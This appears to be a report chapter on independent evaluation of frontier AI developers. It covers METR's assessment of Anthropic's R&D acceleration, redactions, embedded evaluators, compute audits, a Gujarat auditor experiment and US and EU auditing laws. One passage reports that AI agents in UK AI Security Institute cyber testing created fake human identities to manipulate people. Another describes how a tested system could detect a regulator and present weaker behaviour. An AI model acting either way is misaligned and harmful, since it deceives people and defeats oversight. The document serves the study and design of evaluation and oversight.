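The most extensive published example of outside access concerns whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, which would meet the company's AI research threshold.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

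Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR could compare Anthropic's figures with one another and question the people who produced them, but it did not repeat the tests, so under-elicitation could still have affected the scores. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, though it gave more access than METR expected.

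METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or method. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices.

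The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier figures were too low, recent progress would look faster than it was.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, because faster progress could have other causes, such as hiring. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It subjectively estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. Staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up by less than that, because an engineer who can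 write an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

Access also showed how the company had described a result close to the threshold. Its public report in August said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

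Both descriptions fit the figure of 1.97, but a reader of the public report would not have known how close the company was. This isn't good evidence of deception, since Anthropic gave the private version to an outside evaluator who could criticise the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

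METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic had already warned them of this before METR published, so the timing doesn't show that METR's findings changed the company's mind.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

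An evaluator's right to disclose redactions makes it harder for a company to mislead readers by removing only the inconvenient evidence. Suppose six of an evaluator's ten findings suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company secretly removed five of those six, readers would see one finding for a crossing and four against. If the evaluator can state its overall conclusion and disclose that it depends on redacted findings, readers know that the visible evidence is incomplete, but they still can't judge whether the evaluator weighed the hidden findings well.

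That limitation matters a lot in the Anthropic case because the public estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers could argue either that little had changed or that progress had nearly tripled. METR settled on about 2 partly because of evidence that the public cannot see. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic told METR it had made the redactions because the information could help other companies develop AI faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible for details of training methods, but an outsider can't tell whether it applies to every redaction.

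In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. On this view, outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also makes it easier to notice when an evaluator is too friendly to the company it is evaluating.

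METR came closer to this standard when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Cotra, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of it. But if Anthropic had been unable to redact anything, it would probably have shared less, and METR might never have seen the private estimate.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works in the developer's office, reads internal messages and attends meetings may hear about a discarded test that a visiting tester wouldn't know to request.

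On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these teams would be free to publish what they found. In October Anthropic brought in six METR employees but kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The right to publish is therefore narrower than Amodei's plan suggested.

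Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Access does not guarantee good testing. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Embedded evaluators may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. Because they use company laptops, a dishonest developer could also monitor their tests and prepare its next model for those tests. Evaluators could reduce that risk by keeping some tests on their own systems until the day they run them.

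The arrangement is voluntary, so other companies don't have to copy it and Anthropic could end it. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't settle what the evaluators may see.

### Government testers and the EU rule

Governments can test models too, and they may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that private testers don't. The UK's AI Security Institute has had early access to some models, and its tests of Mythos Preview showed why testers may need access to more than one version of a model.

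The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests advanced models. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without permission because anyone can download the weights. For a closed model, a voluntary agreement leaves the developer with much more control over what the government sees.

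European law gives officials more power, but the AI Act doesn't generally require outside testing. Constantin argues that much of Amodei's plan has been law in the EU since August 2025. He cites Article 55, which requires documented adversarial testing of systemic-risk models. But providers can do that testing themselves, and Article 55 doesn't require them to give outside evaluators desks or access to internal data.

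The EU's Code of Practice goes further for the companies that have signed it. They must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. There are two exceptions. The first is the exemption for models similar to an earlier safe model. The second applies if a company searches early for outside evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

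Both exceptions are reasonable. A second full evaluation of a slightly weaker model would waste scarce testers' time, and a company can't hire experts who aren't available. But a developer can help bring about either one. It could limit its own tests, or offer such poor access or so little time that qualified evaluators turn the work down. The AI Office could ask to see the terms offered to evaluators in any unsuccessful search, and the elicitation methods behind any claim that a model is similar to an earlier one.

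The Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access helps correct a score that was too low, though by then the model is already in use.

### How verified compute disclosures would work

An auditor could check training compute without testing a model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses, and that an outside auditor verify the figures. The system is meant to check whether a company is slowing its research, but parts of it could also expose understated training compute.

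Each company would first log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data used, and any other jobs it started. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later used the material for training. The log would omit the text of requests from customers whose contracts prohibit the company from keeping it.

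The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable. AI systems would do some of the sorting and people the rest. The company would also estimate how much of its computing capacity stood idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the total, customers take 19 per cent and 7 per cent is idle. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and research that adds little capability.

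Companies might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with their method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects they had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The sample would discourage large misclassifications. If 10 per cent of the computing in that category really went to capabilities research, 30 random draws would include at least one wrongly classified project about 96 per cent of the time. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. These figures assume the auditor would recognise a misclassified project from its description.

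A company could also keep some of its work out of the log by doing it on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about outside computing and misclassified research. They note that both can happen without explicit deception, since many projects improve safety and capability at once. They recommend that each disclosure state that the company has used neither loophole.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to find loopholes. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed design, not an error rate measured at a company, and in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

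How much a 6 per cent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a rule limits capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing, and the company reports using exactly that much. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported amount, the true share could be about 15.9 per cent. If it is 6 per cent of all the company's computing, the true share could be 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows.

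A 6 per cent error in a model's reported total would rarely put the model on the wrong side of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It could for a model reported at 9.6 × 10^25, but not for one at 5 × 10^25, so auditors could concentrate on models with reported totals above about 9.4 × 10^25.

The proposed log would need a separate field for the saved model from which each training job began. It already links research jobs to the jobs they started, and an auditor might find the starting model in the code. But a separate field would make it much easier to add up the stages of a divided run and to find the teacher behind a distilled model.

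### Theft, trade secrets, delay and a shortage of testers

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. Stolen weights would let someone else run a dangerous model without safeguards, and every additional account is another one an attacker could use to reach them. But most tests don't require a copy of the weights. Testers can send questions, read the model's reasoning and even fine-tune it while it stays on the developer's servers.

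Testers are still attractive targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data, according to METR (2026). METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Working on the developer's premises reduces the danger but gives the developer more control over the tests.

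Tests can also cause harm. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Outside testers who use models with fewer safeguards therefore need containment at least as strong as the developer's.

Confidentiality rules partly protect trade secrets. At METR, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see a private model's answers, and colleagues refer to the model by a codename (METR, 2026). These rules prevent accidental leaks, but they also leave fewer people at METR able to check the work. A company could give regulators a full report and publish a redacted one. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full METR report. That would let more people check the conclusion, but each new reader would increase the risk of a leak.

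In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost the developer $150 million in sales, so a test lasting 20 business days would cost about $70 million if the release had to wait for it. Developers can avoid most of that cost by giving testers access during training, or by having them assess the company at regular intervals, as in METR's four-company pilot. But results from an unfinished model may understate what the finished model can do, and a regular assessment may come too late. METR's pilot, for example, covered a period that ended on 16 March, and the report was published in May.

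The shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve. METR needed about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. At that rate, covering four kinds of risk at five companies at once would take about 50 people, more than the 36 in the European Commission's evaluation unit in August. METR says it also assists the European AI Office and works with the UK institute, so governments and companies partly draw on the same experts.

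Standard log formats and reusable tests would let each expert cover more models. Testers could also spend most of their time on results close to a threshold, where a mistake is most likely. But a developer that knew this would have a reason to report a much lower score, such as 40 instead of 48, so testers would also need to check some low scores at random.

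## Appointing testers and penalising false reports

A tester with full access can still have a reason to report a low score. If the developer chooses the tester, pays it or decides whether to give it access again next year, the tester's income or future work depends on the company it is judging.

Even if every tester is honest, a developer can bias the published result by commissioning several testers and publishing only the report with the lowest score. This gives it the same advantage as running its own test several times and publishing the lowest score.

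Testers paid by the developer have a motive to be lenient, because a strict tester may lose the client. A tester that takes no money may still need the developer's goodwill, as METR acknowledged about its pilot with four companies.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

The most direct evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

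Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired private firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

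The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 in the old system.
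- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table shows the results for particles in the air, such as soot and dust.

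| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' reports clustered just under the limit, much as French firms clustered at 49 declared employees. If the plants had kept their emissions slightly below the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

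Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by about 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants in the new one. Their incentives therefore seem to explain the difference better than their competence or character.

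Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

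The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. Plants apparently changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only when they expected a serious penalty.

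The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped on its own, but that comparison was not randomised. Two years was also too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the colleges. The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant, and warned that both figures rested on strong assumptions.

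### What may not carry over to AI

Accurate readings of emissions from the same chimney should roughly agree, but two capability evaluations may agree because both testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. A bonus for matching scores could therefore reward shared mistakes. An AI regulator could instead pay a bonus to a tester that gets a higher score than anyone else, provided that others can reproduce it.

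Gujarat also had many more auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the study's first year, whereas only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Random assignment does little if only two qualified testers exist and the developer has good relations with both.

Testers also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields might need assignments longer than a year. An AI regulator could assign a tester to a developer for three years and then move the tester to another developer, although this would give the tester and developer more time to become friendly.

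Rechecks deter false reports less when each tester writes few reports. If a tester falsifies 15 reports and the regulator rechecks a random 20 per cent of all reports, the regulator has about a 96 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of the false ones. If a tester falsifies two reports, the chance is only 36 per cent. The regulator would have to recheck 80 per cent of reports to catch the second tester as reliably as the first.

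A well-known AI tester probably has more to lose from a false report than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with few auditors. But they point to recent history in the United States, where even very concentrated audit markets did not reliably produce accurate reports without regulatory oversight.

### Who appoints AI testers now

METR relies on donations, and taxpayers fund the government institutes in Britain and the United States. Unlike most auditors, these testers therefore don't depend on fees from the companies they examine. But a company can still refuse to let METR test its models again, and the government institutes mostly test closed models under voluntary agreements.

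The prospect of a job can also influence a tester. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed in the report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives AI incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone was biased, but they make strict independence harder to achieve.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for the designation, and procedures for deciding when to suspend or remove it, by 1 January 2028. The procedures must cover conflicts of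 interest, misleading audit reports and weak cybersecurity, among other failures.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire one of these organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay the organisation reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. That rule would prevent a bonus for a score below 50, but it would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient organisation or replacing a strict one.

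The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before carrying out a covered audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors must avoid financial and business interests that could impair their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version apparently lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends, unless some other rule prevents it.

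The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer a violation to the Attorney General. Gujarat could also withdraw an auditor's certification, yet false reports were common. Registration alone is therefore unlikely to prevent false reports if nobody repeats the auditors' work and companies can still choose their auditors.

Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This differs from a capability evaluation. If a developer's safety framework allows one attempt per task, an auditor could correctly confirm that the developer followed it, even though ten attempts would have put the model over the threshold.

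Illinois goes further, requiring large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system.

California's November recommendations would require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The governor's office reports that Newsom had ordered agencies to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405, but the new requirements are still proposals. The announcement leaves open who would choose and pay the testers.

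| Arrangement | Status | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Voluntary | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Usually the company, unless it agrees otherwise |
| SB 813 | Law, but companies need not use it | The company |
| AB 1405 | Law, with registration compulsory for auditors from 2029 | The company, from registered auditors |
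| Illinois annual audits | Law, compulsory from 2028 | The company |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Not yet settled |

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could choose and pay those testers themselves without breaking the pledge.

None of the arrangements in the table combines random assignment, central payment and unannounced rechecks. California could add all three to a compulsory system. For example, the state could charge each large developer a fee, put the money into a common fund and assign testers from the registry. AB 1405 already creates a fund for auditors' registration fees, but that money pays for running the registry, not for tests.

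### Penalties for false reports

Only the Attorney General can enforce the civil penalty in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, so a customer or rival who discovers a false report cannot sue to collect it. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both maximums are small compared with the $200 million that the developer in the earlier example saves by staying below the threshold.

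Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, and refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A 50 per cent chance of detection would make the average fine €300 million, enough to outweigh a saving of €200 million from a false report, but a 20 per cent chance would make it only €120 million.

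The EU can fine a provider for negligence as well as for deliberate violations. This matters for under-elicitation, because a developer that skipped obvious methods may sincerely believe its low score. In California, the outcome would depend on whether such weak testing was reasonable, because SB 53 has a good-faith exception. The Commission has to prove negligence, which will be easier once regulators and testers agree on what a competent test includes.

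The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial claims in any state. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC could bring a case against a developer that advertised a model as unable to help hackers while hiding tests that showed otherwise. It used this power against Volkswagen in 2016 over its advertisements for "clean" diesel cars.

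This power is less suited to a false figure that a developer sends only to a regulator, because no customer relied on it. Customers may also welcome a model that is more capable than advertised. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It usually obtains an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Gaps in whistleblower protection

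SB 53's special protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that the company has split a training run, or a salesperson who hears that a new model is being called an update, may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

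California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a suspected violation of law to the authorities. Cases where the company may not have broken any law are harder. For example, if a developer stops testing early, as its framework allows, an employee who complains may have neither a violation nor an obvious danger to report.

Employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy can encourage people to come forward, but the public may never learn how many reports there were or whether the state investigated them.

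Outside testers are in a weaker position because they don't work for the developer. AB 1405 will prohibit registered auditors from punishing their own staff for certain disclosures, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will invite the audit firm back. Illinois has created confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. EU whistleblower rules, which have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, protect contractors as well as employees.

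### Duties that rise gradually

Regulators can also phase in the duties, so that a developer gains less from a score just below the threshold. In the opening example, all the duties begin at a score of 50 and cost $200 million. Suppose they instead begin at 46, cost $20 million at that score, and rise by $20 million per point until they reach the full $200 million at 55. A developer whose model truly scores 51 then saves $40 million, rather than $200 million, by reporting 49.

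Gradual duties also make enforcement easier. The table shows how much the developer would have to lose beyond the fine, such as from lawsuits and lost customers, for the risk of being caught to deter that understatement. It assumes that the fine is $1 million and that a retest detects the understatement 90 per cent of the time.

| Share of results that the regulator retests | All duties begin at 50 | Duties rise from 46 to 55 |
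|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,110 million | $221 million |
| 56% | $399 million | $79 million |

The disadvantage is that developers of models scoring between 46 and 49 now pay up to $80 million for duties they would otherwise have avoided. Each point also adds $20 million in costs, so developers have a small incentive to understate capability across the whole range instead of a large one near 50. Some duties are also hard to divide. A company can report more often as its model improves, but a partial security system may not prevent theft, and a capability cap cannot partly stop development.

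### Safety margins that depend on the test

A regulator that worries about models scoring 50 or more could start the duties at 45. A developer that understates its model's score by 4 points would then avoid the duties only if the true score was below 49, which is still under the level that worries the regulator. This margin protects the public from small understatements, but it doesn't make reports more honest, because developers now have a reason to report 44.

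A margin that depends on the quality of the test would give developers a reason to test properly. Suppose the duties begin at a score of 40 after a quick test but at 47 after a thorough one. A developer whose model scored 44 in the quick test would face the full $200 million. If a thorough test had an 80 per cent chance of producing a score below 47, it would save the developer $160 million on average. With the fixed threshold in the earlier example, an extra week of elicitation would instead cost the developer $40 million on average.

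The regulator would need detailed standards for a thorough test, and a developer could technically meet them by running many weak attempts. The developer of a harmless model would also have to pay for the better test or accept the duties. The expense might be minor for a large company but serious for a startup.

### Treating untested models as over the line

If a developer can avoid duties by not testing, it may prefer not to know whether its model is above the threshold. A rule could remove that option by presuming that an untested model is above the threshold until a good enough test shows otherwise. The EU's compute threshold already works in a similar way.

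The presumption would be far too broad if it applied to every AI model, since most are nowhere near dangerous. A low compute threshold could exclude them, but some capable models might also fall below it. The presumption would also have to cover new versions, or a developer could test a weak early version and release a stronger one under the same result.

A presumption is most burdensome when it triggers a cap. If qualified testers are busy for three months, the developer of a harmless model would have to wait three months for permission to continue. A regulator could let the developer proceed under temporary safeguards meanwhile, but this would carry some risk if the model turned out to be over the threshold.

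### Unannounced retests

The auditors in Gujarat knew that the colleges might repeat some of their readings, but not which ones. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it will retest a fixed share of results without revealing which ones. Developers would have to keep each tested version of a model, along with the prompts and tools, so that the regulator could repeat the original test before trying better methods.

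Testers will find it hard to surprise a developer completely when the model runs on the developer's servers. The company could recognise the regulator's account and supply a weaker version, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Testers could use ordinary customer accounts to check whether they were getting the same model as everyone else. For helpful-only versions, which customers can't use, they would have to rely on logs and inspections.

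Retests need skilled staff, but not necessarily many. Suppose developers report 30 important results a year and the regulator retests 20 per cent of them. If each of the six retests takes five people four weeks, the total is 120 person-weeks, or less than three full-time staff for a year. Retesting 80 per cent would take about ten staff. The regulator would also need computing and security, and a developer might lose some staff time during each visit.

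A higher score on a retest does not prove that the developer lied, because elicitation methods improve over time. The regulator should therefore score the model twice, once with the methods available at the time of the original test and once with the best current methods. The first score helps the regulator decide whether to penalise the developer, and the second helps it decide whether the duties should apply now.

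### The case against mandatory outside testing

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed both of California's auditing bills, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, Xinhua reports. OpenAI is a member of the BSA.

In a letter to SB 813's author, BSA (2026) argued that the state was creating a class of official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed outside checks. Methods for auditing AI are still changing, and a state designation could favour one approach too early. For instance, a rule written in 2024 that required testers to give models a single attempt without tools would now produce seriously misleading scores.

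The association also objected that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require anyone independent to validate their methods. This is a strong objection, because an incompetent tester with an official title could make a low score look more reliable than it is. It is also a reason to recheck testers' work and publish their track records. The association preferred international standards and accreditation. These would save companies from repeating similar audits in every state, but could take years to agree.

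The BSA recommends instead that developers of high-risk AI run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. Both are useful, and a company's staff may notice problems that an outside tester would miss. But the developer would still be judging its own model, so its conflict of interest near the threshold would remain.

The last main concern in the letter is that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. Under SB 813, the fact that a company was audited under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Companies might therefore feel they have to buy audits as a legal defence. The BSA wanted the law to stop courts from treating the lack of an audit, by itself, as proof of fault. That would protect small companies that cannot afford an audit, but it would also give developers that expect a bad result less reason to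 commission one.
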